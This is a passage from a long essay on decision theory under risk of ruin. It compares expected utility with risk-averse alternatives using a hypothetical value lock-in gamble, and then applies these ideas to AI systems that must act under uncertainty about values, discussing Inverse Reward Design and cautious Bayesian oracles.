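Taleb and colleagues also argue that if a small "one-off" risk of ruin seems reasonable, the next one will too, and anyone who keeps accepting such risks will "go bust with probability 1". They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

If each exposure carries an independent risk p of ruin, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% risk taken 100 times has about a 63% chance of ending in ruin. The same formula gives the roughly 20% chance of surviving ten lock-in gambles.

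Ruin is eventually certain if p stays constant, but not if the risks shrink quickly enough. The table shows the chance of survival for three series of risks that each start at 1%.

| Risk in successive rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% … | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% … | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1%, 1/2%, 1/4%, 1/8% … | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

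The total chance of ruin is at most the sum of the separate risks. In the last row that sum is 2%, so the chance of surviving forever is at least 98%. More generally, survival remains possible forever if the sum is finite and no single round is certain to bring ruin, because the risks after some point must then add up to less than 100%. In the middle row, the risks shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. Ruin is then certain eventually, although a civilisation would still have about an 87% chance of lasting a million rounds.

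For a choice that happens only once, n is 1 and the formula gives p. Taleb's warning applies to a company that releases one dangerous technology, because the company will probably want to release another. The warning applies much less to a lock-in, which nobody can repeat.

### Judging the whole policy

Expected-utility theory accounts for accumulating risk if people evaluate the whole policy. Suppose the future is worth 100, and each technology in a series would add 1.5 but carries a 1% risk of making the future worthless. A risk-neutral planner should approve the first, because the expected value would rise to 0.99 × 101.5, or about 100.5. If planners approve a hundred for the same reason, the expected value falls to 0.366 × 250, or about 91.5, which is less than the 100 they would have by approving none.

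They forget that each new technology also puts the earlier gains at risk. A planner who remembers this will approve 33 technologies and then stop, for an expected value of about 107. A planner with square-root utility would not approve even the first. Arbital similarly advises anyone who wants to keep playing a game for a long time to include the expected loss from absorbing states in the calculation.

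Small risks of ruin add up when repeated, but that does not support forbidding even a single one. This much stronger position requires giving special importance to complete safety. Under expected utility, as Stefánsson explains, reducing the risk of a catastrophe from 1% to zero is worth exactly as much as reducing it from 51% to 50%. People who would pay far more for the first reduction resemble those who chose the certain 100 million in Allais's problem.

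### Objections to an absolute ban

Almost no option is completely safe. Even the slow path carries some risk of extinction, so a strict ban on risking ruin would rule out every option, including doing nothing. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. But any people who looked back would find that their planet had survived, however poor its chances had been. And if some risks are small enough to ignore, someone has to choose how large a risk must be before the ban applies.

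A ban also gives no guidance when every option carries a serious risk. Weitzman asks how to compare the dangers of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as geoengineering. Under a ban, as with logarithmic utility, a 1% risk of ruin is as bad as a 50% risk. A defender could instead recommend the option with the lowest probability of ruin and consider other benefits only to break ties. That would rank the options, but even the smallest reduction in risk would then justify any sacrifice, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

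Even deciding which actions the ban covers can be hard. Weitzman thought genetically modified crops much less dangerous than climate change, because nature has already tried countless genetic combinations and kept only the fittest. Taleb and colleagues disagree, arguing that natural selection tests changes slowly and locally, whereas farmers plant a modified crop over huge areas at once. Deciding between these views requires estimating how likely the crops are to cause a catastrophe, but the ban was attractive partly because it seemed to make such estimates unnecessary.

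People also accept tiny risks of death for small gains. Stefánsson, like Savage, gives the example of crossing a road, here to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Taleb and colleagues answer that pedestrians look before they cross, that everyone dies eventually, and that one person's death does not spread to the rest of humanity. These are good reasons to think extinction far worse than a single death, and so to accept only a much lower probability of it, but they do not show that the acceptable probability is zero.

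Suppose the group could raise the value of the slow path from 80 to 81 by accepting a small risk of ending up with 0. A risk-neutral group should accept a risk of up to about 1.2%, and the square-root group up to about 0.6%. Under a ban on risking ruin, the group would have to refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk.

### A billion pills

Some people do refuse at such odds. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) report in *Valuing life* that in February 1998, 64 people considered a hypothetical offer of $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly. About half accepted.

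Blasco and Chichilnisky (*Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, 2018) calculate that a risk-neutral person who refuses the $220,000 must value their life at more than $220 trillion, whereas economists usually estimate the value of a life at $1.7 million to $7 million. A curved utility function can explain a refusal without so high a value. But some people said they would refuse no matter how many harmless pills there were. Expected utility cannot explain that, because as the risk shrinks toward zero, the offer becomes almost the same as a free $220,000.

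Chichilnisky's alternative rule adds a separate weight for the catastrophic outcome, and this weight stays the same however unlikely the outcome is. For someone who values their life at $3 million, a weight of a little over 7% is enough to make them refuse the gamble at any odds.

This rule describes the refusals well but is hard to apply consistently. A person with a 0.2% chance of dying this year runs a one-in-a-billion risk of death about every 16 seconds, so death is also a possible outcome of refusing the pill. If the rule gives the same extra weight to death in both cases, the weights practically cancel, and the choice depends on expected utility again.

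The experiment is good evidence that people disagree about tiny risks of death, at least when the risks are hypothetical, but much weaker evidence that those who refused the pill were right. Chanel and Chichilnisky had themselves found in an earlier paper, *The influence of fear in decisions* (2009), that fear leads some people to "focus excessively" on catastrophic outcomes. The pill would also endanger only the person who took it, whereas a gamble with humanity's future would endanger everyone.

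### A limit on total risk

The ruin argument is most convincing as a case for limiting the total risk a policy creates. A civilisation might decide, for example, that new technologies may add no more than a 1% chance of ruin over the next century. It could approve about a hundred projects with a risk of 0.01% each, or ten with a risk of 0.1%. After that it would have to refuse further projects or make existing ones safer. If it halved the limit every century, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%.

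Such a limit avoids the main problems with a ban. It allows small risks and lets people compare options by how much of the limit they use up. It also prevents a mistake regulators can make when they ignore every risk below a certain size. Stefánsson points out that each chemical in a set may be safe enough to ignore even though the whole set is not.

An expected-utility maximizer could support a limit for practical reasons. Separate agencies may each approve their own projects without adding up the risks, and estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable. But the maximizer would not treat the limit as absolute. Someone has to choose the figure by weighing safety against what the projects could achieve, and a project that slightly exceeded it might still be worth approving if its benefits were large enough.

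The lock-in's 15% risk would far exceed a 1% limit. But if the slow path were not certain, a limit that covered every source of ruin could also count against waiting. For example, if waiting carried a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, and a successful lock-in would end that risk, the cumulative risk of waiting would pass 15% after about 82 years.

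## 2009 to 2022: whether the long run forces risk neutrality on one-time choices

Planners who must limit their total risk judge their gambles together and take fewer of them. But several philosophers have argued that judging gambles together should usually make people bolder, because wins and losses over a lifetime largely cancel out. If so, even a cautious person should rank almost every option by expected value. The lock-in might be an exception, since nothing else people face is large enough to offset it.

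### Armstrong's exception for extreme events

Even preferences that are not cyclical can expose a person to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves them surely worse off. The group that switches from the slow path to locking in when it hears of a 90% chance that a rival has already fixed the future is an example. It would pay a small fee to change its plan. If it then learned that no rival had acted, it would pay a second fee to change back. If it learned instead that the rival had already fixed the future, it would have paid the first fee for nothing.

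Stuart Armstrong held in *In conclusion* (2009) that only people who satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can avoid such losses. Armstrong added that even people who dislike a wide spread of results in itself should usually follow expected utility, because the spread narrows once they pool many decisions. Keeping a second rule for special occasions would also force them to check constantly which rule applied.

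Neither argument covers an extreme event that a person meets only once. Armstrong's examples include Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money in return for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward, and the risk to humanity from a rogue AI. Nobody is going to run a money pump on such a decision, and there are too few similar decisions to pool. Armstrong concluded that in these cases expected utility is "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity".

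That conclusion follows only if exploitation and pooling are the only reasons to accept the axioms. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* (2022) also describes a small money pump, but bases the case for expected utility on general constraints that seem plausible in themselves. The group above has a plan that it expects to abandon as soon as it can carry it out, which looks like a defect even if no trader can profit from it. People who value certainty, as Allais did, can answer that the news restored a guarantee, giving the group a reason to change its mind. The disagreement is then about the independence axiom itself, and the absence of traders doesn't support either side.

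Armstrong suggested penalising options with an enormous standard deviation, as long as such options are rare. In a simple version, the group subtracts 0.15 times the standard deviation from the expected value. Locking in then scores 85 − 0.15 × 35.7, or about 79.6, just below the slow path's 80. But a group otherwise certain to get a worthless future, which scores 0, would turn down a free 1% chance of a future worth 100. That chance has an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, so it scores about −0.5. Reserving the penalty for enormous deviations doesn't solve the problem, because the group would still turn down a free, small chance of an enormous prize.

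### Buchak's risk function

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), avoids this fault. To apply it, a chooser lists an option's possible utilities from worst to best, u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. If Pⱼ is the probability of getting at least uⱼ, the option's score is

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The chooser starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. This *risk function* never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example for a cautious person is r(p) = p², which gives unlikely improvements much less weight.

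If utility equals value and r(p) = p², locking in gets a score of 0.85² × 100 = 72.25, and the slow path gets 80. A gamble with a 0.5 chance of 100, a 0.3 chance of 80 and a 0.2 chance of 0 gets 0.8² × 80 + 0.5² × 20 = 56.2, although its expected value is 74. With this risk function, an option's score equals the average result of drawing from it twice and keeping the worse outcome.

Buchak's chooser and the square-root group both value the lock-in gamble at a sure 72.25, but for different reasons. Buchak's chooser, like the coffee drinker, wants a guaranteed minimum. They therefore respond differently to good fortune elsewhere. If there were a second world worth 80 for certain, the square-root group would lock in, as the earlier calculation showed. Buchak's chooser would still refuse, because the certain 80 raises both scores equally, to 152.25 for locking in and 160 for refusing.

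Buchak's theory also allows the choices people usually make in Allais's problem. Someone with square-root utility for money and r(p) = p² scores the certain 100 million at 10 and the alternative at about 9.92, and so prefers certainty. In the second problem, the same person scores the smaller chance of 500 million at about 0.22 and the larger chance of 100 million at about 0.12, and so prefers the smaller chance of 500 million.

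Thoma (2019) writes in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that Buchak intends the utility function to describe a person's goals and the risk function to describe how cautiously or boldly they pursue them. Many of the examples that make the theory attractive involve small stakes, where curved utility gives strange results. Thoma cites a calculation by the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler, which shows that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum at all.

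### A lifetime of gambles

Buchak's theory easily explains Samuelson's lunchtime colleague. Thoma supposes that the colleague values every dollar equally and has the risk function p². One coin-flip bet to win $200 or lose $100 scores −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, so he refuses it. Two bets score −$12.50, three score about $9, and a hundred score about $4,155. (Thoma gives a slightly lower figure for the hundred.) He can therefore refuse one bet at every level of wealth and still accept a hundred, which Samuelson proved an expected-utility maximizer cannot do.

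But people rarely face one gamble in isolation. Thoma observes that we choose how to get to work and where to eat lunch every day, and that the safe option is often a little worse on average than the risky one. Suppose the colleague gets Samuelson's offer on a hundred consecutive days. If he is a *resolute* chooser, he picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, so he accepts every day. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts his own later choices and works backward from them. He knows that on the last day he will face a single bet and refuse it. The bet on the day before is then effectively a single bet too, and so on back to the first day. He therefore refuses all hundred, although on the first morning he would have paid up to $4,155 to commit himself to accepting them.

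Thoma assumes resolute choice, which many critics of expected utility favour because it avoids this kind of waste. She adds that people may simplify a decision by considering it by itself only if they have good reason to think they would decide the same way with their whole life in view. This standard is related to Savage's worry about small worlds. The colleague has no such reason, because with his whole life in view he should accept nearly every small bet that is favourable on average, so his risk function hardly affects what he does.

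A defender of Buchak could give up either assumption. But if people are free to consider their choices one at a time or in groups, the colleague could accept all the bets, refuse them all or take every third one, all with the same risk function. Thoma concludes that the function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk or give much guidance. She limits this conclusion to gambles with small stakes.

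Zhao makes a similar argument about moral choices in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* (2021). An official can choose a treatment with a 50% chance of saving all 1,000 people infected with a disease, or one that will certainly save 400. Many people would choose the second. But if health agencies faced a hundred such independent outbreaks, always choosing the first treatment would have about a 97% chance of saving more lives than always choosing the second. Someone with the risk function p² would prefer the riskier policy if there were at least eight outbreaks.

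Zhao argues that anyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer to maximize expected value across any long series of independent choices, even if the choices differ, and should therefore do so in each one. Extraordinary risk aversion here means that utility falls exponentially or faster as losses grow. Someone with few choices left can consider everyone's choices together and follow the rule that would be best if everybody followed it. This resembles Peirce's community of reasoners, except that Zhao doesn't need the community to assign a probability to a single gamble.

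Zhao allows two exceptions that matter for the lock-in. One is a decision whose stakes far exceed those of every other decision in a person's life, such as a choice between a 50% chance of saving a million people and saving 400,000 for certain. The other is uncertainty about morality. Outbreaks in different cities can go well or badly independently, but a moral theory that is false on one occasion is false on all of them. The group's 15% risk is mostly of this kind. If the same group locked the same values into 1,000 worlds, it would be right in all of them or wrong in all. One could count on about 850 successes only if 1,000 groups made the choice and their mistakes were independent.

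### What Wilkinson's theorems leave out

Thoma had only speculated that a mixture of different gambles would have the same effect as repeating one. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022), Wilkinson offers proofs of this but argues that they don't make risk aversion pointless.

Two of Wilkinson's four theorems are about repetition. According to the first, if one option has a higher expected value than another, enough independent repetitions of it will have a higher expected utility than the same number of repetitions of the other. The second establishes the same result for Buchak's theory, provided that the risk function has no jumps. The other two theorems, again one for each theory, are about a choice that a person makes only once. The person should still take the option with the higher expected value if enough other independent gambles of limited size follow.

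For expected utility, Wilkinson excludes straight and exponential utility curves, because people with these curves are equally willing to take a bet at every level of wealth. But some people whose utility curve is the sum of two exponential curves also refuse certain favourable bets at every level of wealth. Samuelson's proof applies to them too, so Wilkinson should also have excluded them, as Zhao's condition does.

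Even where the theorems hold, they guarantee only that some number of gambles is enough, and that number may be larger than anyone will ever face. In Wilkinson's example, a donor chooses which of two charities will get $50 to prevent blindness. One will certainly cure one person. The other lobbies governments to improve sanitation and has a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases, for an expected value of 1.01. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number cured, the second charity is better only when there are more than 2,540 such choices. If it is the logarithm of one more than the number cured, there must be at least 5,060.

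Wilkinson gives much lower figures for Buchak's theory, 11 choices for the risk function p² and 55 for p⁴, but these are mistaken. Over 11 choices, the lobbying charity scores only about 1.1 under p², compared with 11 for the safe one, because it will probably achieve nothing. By Buchak's formula, the lobbying charity overtakes the safe one after about 320,000 choices for p² and a little over a million for p⁴. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case, since nobody makes 320,000 donations. The numbers are high because the lobbying charity is only 1% better on average. With a larger advantage, as in Zhao's outbreaks, far fewer choices are enough.

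Wilkinson's most important result for one-time choices is that, however many other gambles a person faces, some choice has stakes high enough for risk aversion to change which option they should take. Suppose someone with the risk function p² will also face 10,000 coin tosses, each worth 2 or nothing. They are offered a gamble with the same proportions as the lock-in, an 85% chance of X instead of 0.8X for certain. They should accept it only if X is less than about 150. With a million tosses, that limit rises only to about 1,500, because the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

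Thoma thinks a theory that agrees with expected utility about small gambles offers no real alternative to it. Wilkinson replies that it is most important for a moral theory to be right about rare, enormous decisions, such as Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. Wilkinson seems right, and the lock-in is a more extreme case than either of these.

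A group can be resolute and still refuse the lock-in. A resolute group follows the best overall plan, which need not apply one rule to every choice. By the cautious group's own standard, maximizing expected value in everyday matters and refusing the lock-in is a better plan than always maximizing expected value. Wilkinson also considers sophisticated choosers, who come close to maximizing expected value early in life but may be cautious in their final decisions, when few other gambles remain. The lock-in resembles such a final decision, because no later choice of the same size will follow it.

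### Uncertainty about everything else

A single choice can also look less risky because of events the chooser does not control. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers a planner with the risk function p² who can take an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. By itself, the gamble scores −0.25. If the planner is certain that society will otherwise have 100 units, accepting still lowers the score, from 100 to 99.75. But if society's total could be anywhere from −5 to 205, accepting raises the score from about 62.03 to 62.27, because the gamble adds very little to the risk society already faces.

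Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) shows that enough *background uncertainty* of this kind can make attitudes to risk irrelevant. The proof relies on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Hardly anyone disputes that people should avoid dominated options, and both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory forbid choosing them.

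Tarsney's basic case is an act that will either save two lives or cause one death, with equal probability. By itself, it doesn't dominate doing nothing. Now suppose the chooser cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is. For any target, the act can bring the total up to the target if it would otherwise fall short by up to 2, and can pull the total below the target if it would otherwise be above by less than 1. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if the chooser thinks every total across both ranges is about equally likely, the act raises the chance of reaching the target. When this holds for every target, the act dominates doing nothing.

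The uncertainty doesn't have to be very large. Tarsney supposes that the chooser is 95% sure of the background total to within 500 lives. An act that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. For ordinary acts of charity, this is a better argument for risk neutrality than the long-run argument, because it doesn't depend on later choices or a resolute plan.

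The argument works only if the background is independent of the choice, large compared with what is at stake, and fairly thick-tailed, meaning that the probabilities of extreme totals don't fall off too fast. In the lock-in example, suppose the background, which is the value of everything other than humanity's future, follows a bell curve. A group with the risk function p² should then lock in if the standard deviation is above about 66. The uncertainty must be much larger for locking in to dominate the slow path, and so be right for every attitude to risk. On the thicker-tailed distribution that Tarsney uses, the range that contains the total with 95% probability would have to be almost 900 units wide, while the best possible human future is worth 100.

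That much independent value would have to exist elsewhere, perhaps in other civilisations. If humanity is alone, or if the group cares only about what happens to humanity, most of this independent value disappears, because the choice determines the future. If an AI system with bad values could spread through space, the fate of other civilisations would also depend on the choice. Background uncertainty therefore only gives a cautious group a reason to lock in if the group believes in a large universe that the choice doesn't affect and cares about the total value in it.

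Stefánsson places a similar limit on the argument in public policy. The argument for accepting a bundle of gambles fails if they tend to succeed or fail together, as lifting COVID-19 restrictions in preschools and in high schools might. Taking a long view is also less reassuring when nobody can stop a failed experiment. Sweden opened its schools to private providers in the 1990s, and Stefánsson reports that most experts now consider the reform harmful, but the providers it created have lobbied successfully to keep it.

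Extinction is the clearest exception, because it prevents all later gambles. Suppose Stefánsson's planner expects a hundred gambles like the one above and is also offered an even chance of gaining 2 units or going extinct. Accepting would cut the planner's score from about 41.5 to about 11. A planner who looked only one or two gambles ahead would have much less to lose and might accept. Taking a longer view therefore makes a planner more willing to take small independent risks but less willing to risk extinction.

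### Reasons that need only one choice

Carlsmith defends expected value without appealing to other gambles. He gives three arguments about the choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and in each he assumes that only lives matter.

One argument defends long shots by combining a series of modest bets. Suppose a person is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a coin toss that will save twice as many or none. Repeating this trade seven times makes saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128 equally good. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 offers a higher chance of saving more people, so it must also be better than saving one person for certain.

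The lock-in gamble can be divided into smaller gambles in the same way. Starting from 80, it is equivalent to four successive steps, each with a 96% chance of making the future about 5.7% better and a 4% chance of leaving nothing. A group that would take every such step should lock in. But the square-root group would refuse each one, so the argument works only against people who would accept the smaller risks but refuse the larger one.

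Carlsmith uses numbered balls to argue for taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving one for certain, without assuming any willingness to gamble. An urn holds 100 balls, and 1,000 people, including Bob, will live if someone draws ball 1. Since all the balls are equally likely, it makes no difference to Bob if ball 2 saves him instead. Carlsmith moves people one at a time until each ball saves ten. The gamble now saves ten people for certain, which is plainly better than saving one.

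With 20 balls, a successful lock-in would put 100 lives on each of 17 and leave three empty. Spreading the 1,700 lives evenly puts 85 on every ball, more than the slow path's 80. Buchak's cautious chooser would say that spreading the lives improves the gamble because it removes the chance of ending up with nothing. Carlsmith can reply that it doesn't improve the gamble for anyone in particular. That reply is strong if only individual lives matter, but someone might also value humanity's survival for its own sake, and so value the first life moved to an empty ball more than the hundredth life on a full one. Carlsmith admits that examples about lives are "easy mode" for expected utility, because the value of each life plausibly doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

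The most persuasive of the three arguments is based on what everyone affected would prefer beforehand. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option will save one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living under that option and a 1% chance under the long shot, so they all want the long shot. Carlsmith asks how choosing the safe option could count as helping them.

The drowning people would all prefer the long shot whatever their attitudes to risk, because each will either live or die and the long shot gives everyone a better chance of living. In the lock-in, attitudes to risk could matter. If 0, 80 and 100 measure how good life will be for the same people, those with square-root utility would all choose the slow path. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) discusses the view that someone who chooses for others should defer to their attitudes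 to risk, and should be cautious when those attitudes are unknown. If we accept that view, Carlsmith's question could favour caution.

If the numbers instead count lives, the people alive now already know they are among the 80. If failure means extinction, locking in lowers their chance of survival from 100% to 85%, so those who care mainly about surviving will object. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian accept that the argument does not apply directly when it is settled in advance who the safe option will save. They reply that it should not matter morally who gets the benefit, so a fixed beneficiary should count for no more than a random one. But the other 20 people will exist only if the lock-in succeeds, and it is unclear whether people who may never exist have preferences to consult.

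A shared fate causes trouble even when everyone already exists. Suppose the 1,000 people who each run a separate 15% risk of death are the last human beings, and they could instead accept a single draw with a 14% chance that everyone dies. If they care only about their own survival, they will all choose the single draw, because it gives each of them a slightly better chance of living. The separate risks, however, would almost certainly leave more than 800 survivors. People who want their children to have a world to live in, or who want humanity to continue, could reasonably accept an extra 1% risk to themselves to avoid a 14% chance of extinction. If they all felt this way, they would all prefer the option with fewer expected survivors.

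## 2017 to 2026: AI systems acting on uncertain values when errors are permanent

Most of the group's 15% risk of failure comes from doubt about which values are right, and Zhao pointed out that this doubt does not average out over many choices. Designers of AI systems face it in practice, because a system may have to act before anyone has worked out exactly what it should aim for.

Suppose the chooser is now an AI system weighing two *value hypotheses*, which are candidate accounts of what is good. It gives a probability of 0.85 to A, which might count only pleasure, and 0.15 to B, which might require that people run their own lives. Shaping the future to serve A alone is worth 100 if A is correct and 0 if B is. A compromise is worth 80 either way. The expected values are again 85 and 80, so a risk-neutral system serves A alone.

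### What a correct prior guarantees

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a system starts with, before it gathers evidence. Suppose this system's prior is correct in the sense that, among 1,000 separate worlds containing systems like it, A is the right account of value in 850 and B in 150. (The idea of moral truth varying between worlds is odd, but what a population wants could easily vary.) Serving A in every world produces a total of 85,000, compared with 80,000 for compromising in every world. No policy that chooses between these options on the same information has a higher average. But serving A makes the future worth nothing in 150 of the worlds, and a system cannot know whether it is in one of them.

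Maximizing expected utility can mean accepting large losses under an improbable hypothesis. With probabilities of 0.85 for A and 0.15 for B, the system will give up as many as 5.7 points under B for every point it gains under A. Serving A alone gains 20 points under A and loses 80 under B, which is less than the 113 the system would accept losing for that gain.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski makes a similar point about a system that optimizes a mixture of possible utility functions. Each function's probability sets the rate at which the system trades it against the others, but does not reserve any share of the future for it. On Demski's rough analysis, the correct function needs a probability above one half to be sure of any consideration. For example, a system that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples has no reason to make some of each. It could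 make an object that works as both, but if that took more than twice as much material, the system would do better to gamble on one or the other.

People who hold B might still accept the system's rule if they had to judge it before knowing which hypothesis would get the higher probability. If the correct hypothesis gets the 0.85 in 85% of cases, whichever one it is, they can expect 85 from the rule and only 80 from a compromise. But the system may be biased against the correct hypothesis, because many learning methods favour simple hypotheses and a full account of what people care about may be complicated. If the correct hypothesis got the higher probability less than 80% of the time, compromising every time would be better.

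Stuart Armstrong commented on Demski's post that the danger is smaller if, under the correct values, a future's worth drops steeply when something essential is missing, and the system takes this into account. In the example, the system would compromise if a future devoted to A were worth less than about −33 under B, instead of 0.

Armstrong agreed that this helps only if the right hypothesis is among those the system considers. Demski doubts that it would be, because the system is a small part of the world, and the world is far more complicated than any list of hypotheses the system could hold. The *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that the actions that look best are usually very different from anything the designers have data about. The system then relies most on its prior in cases where nobody has been able to check it.

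### When one hypothesis uses bigger numbers

The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same under both hypotheses. If everything under B counts for ten times as much, the compromise is worth 800 if B is correct, and its expected value becomes 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 800 = 188. Serving A alone is still worth 85, so the compromise is now the better choice, even though the probabilities and the ranking of the options under each hypothesis have not changed.

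Multiplying by a little over 1.4 would have been enough. If the system also had an option that scored 100 under B on the original scale and 0 under A, it would choose that option once the multiplier passed about 23, even though it gives B only a 15% chance of being right.

In the original lock-in example, a single utility function measured every outcome, so changing its unit affected both options equally. Here there are two functions, each with its own arbitrary unit, and applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to each hypothesis separately gives no rate for converting between them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for AI systems that weigh moral theories by their probability. A theory that measures value in millionths of a unit will get far too much influence unless someone first puts all the theories on a common scale. The paper finds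 no clear way to do this for theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules.

One remedy is to rescale each hypothesis so that its worst possible outcome counts as 0 and its best as 100. This restores the original numbers if 0 and 100 are already the extremes for both A and B. But suppose that some terrible future, which is not among the options, would be worth −300 under A. Rescaling then compresses A's numbers, so the compromise is now worth 95 under A. Its expected value rises to 92.75, compared with 85 for serving A alone, so the terrible future changes the system's choice even though no option leads to it.

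### Inverse Reward Design

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that score highly on a *reward function*. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward function with maps of grass and dirt in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and it may drive into the lava if it follows her function literally.

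Inverse Reward Design treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to pick functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, and works backward from the function she picked to the ones she might have meant. Each candidate is a list of weights, w, for features such as grass and dirt. Its probability is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

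P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and φ lists how much of each feature a robot meets in training when it follows Alice's function. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that give high scores to every kind of behaviour. Lava never appears in training, so its entry in φ is 0 and the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw a sample of candidate reward functions and choose the route with the best worst-case score. They decided against maximizing expected reward because they thought it discarded the uncertainty they had calculated. Reward is a weighted sum of features, so a route's expected reward is its reward under the average weights. If lava might be good or bad and its average weight is 0, a robot that maximizes expected reward treats it as harmless ground. The worst-case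 rule is more extreme than Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which still responds to how likely the worst case is.

In the value example, this rule favours the compromise, whose worst result is 80 instead of 0. It would still do so if B had a probability of only 0.001, as long as B appeared in the sample. But even with a probability of 0.15, B would be missing from about one in five samples of ten.

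The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava square. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, the cautious version reliably avoided lava and did much better than a version that took Alice's function literally. In another test, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered on both sensors.

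Caution also helped when the robot worked from 50 raw sensor readings, with no indicator for lava. All the methods did worse when they relied on a classifier whose only categories were grass, dirt and target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

These experiments compared caution with taking Alice's function literally. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares caution with planning for the average reward, on a small grid with one square of unknown reward. When the agent planned for the average, it scored cutting through the square at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it cut through. When it subtracted two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the score for cutting through fell to 2.7, and it went around. Whether going around was better depends on the square's actual reward.

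### What caution costs

The unfamiliar terrain in Lavaland was always harmful, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid something good it had never seen, such as "a giant pot of gold", just as carefully. They suggest that a robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask its designer. They do not expect the method to work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward function.

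Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. Measured from the compromise, serving A alone gains 20 under A and loses 80 under B. Its worst result is −80, so the system keeps the compromise, which scores 0. Measured from serving A alone, the compromise loses 20 under A and gains 80 under B. Its worst result is −20, so the system serves A alone, which now scores 0. In both cases the system chooses the option used as the reference point. The reference point doesn't affect which option has the higher expected value, because moving the zero point of either hypothesis changes both options' expected values by the same amount.

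Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the difficulty and tried several reference points. The robot did best when it measured rewards relative to the average features from its training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. A choice about the whole future has no such familiar baseline.

Caution can also provide a guarantee about the actual world, which averaging cannot. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of equally wise people with different theories, one of which is true. The others might outvote the member who is right. But if even the most worried member puts the risk of an action below some limit, the true risk must be below it too. Their method therefore judges each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the evidence. With high probability, the true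 risk is no higher than that theory's estimate, as long as the prior gave the true theory some weight.

They tested this idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. At the most cautious settings, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At moderate settings, the results were close to those from averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. A method like this would stop the system from serving A alone if the method counted a worthless future as harm and still considered B plausible at 15%.

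Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, try to avoid excessive caution by making the agent less cautious as its uncertainty shrinks. Their agent first plans for a wide range of possible environments, then narrows the range as it learns, until it is close to maximizing ordinary expected reward. This approach suits an agent that keeps learning but helps less with a final choice.

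### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Many theorems about learning systems concern *regret*, the amount by which a system's total reward falls short of what a better-informed policy would have earned. The usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps. If regret equals the square root of that number, it is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and continues toward zero.

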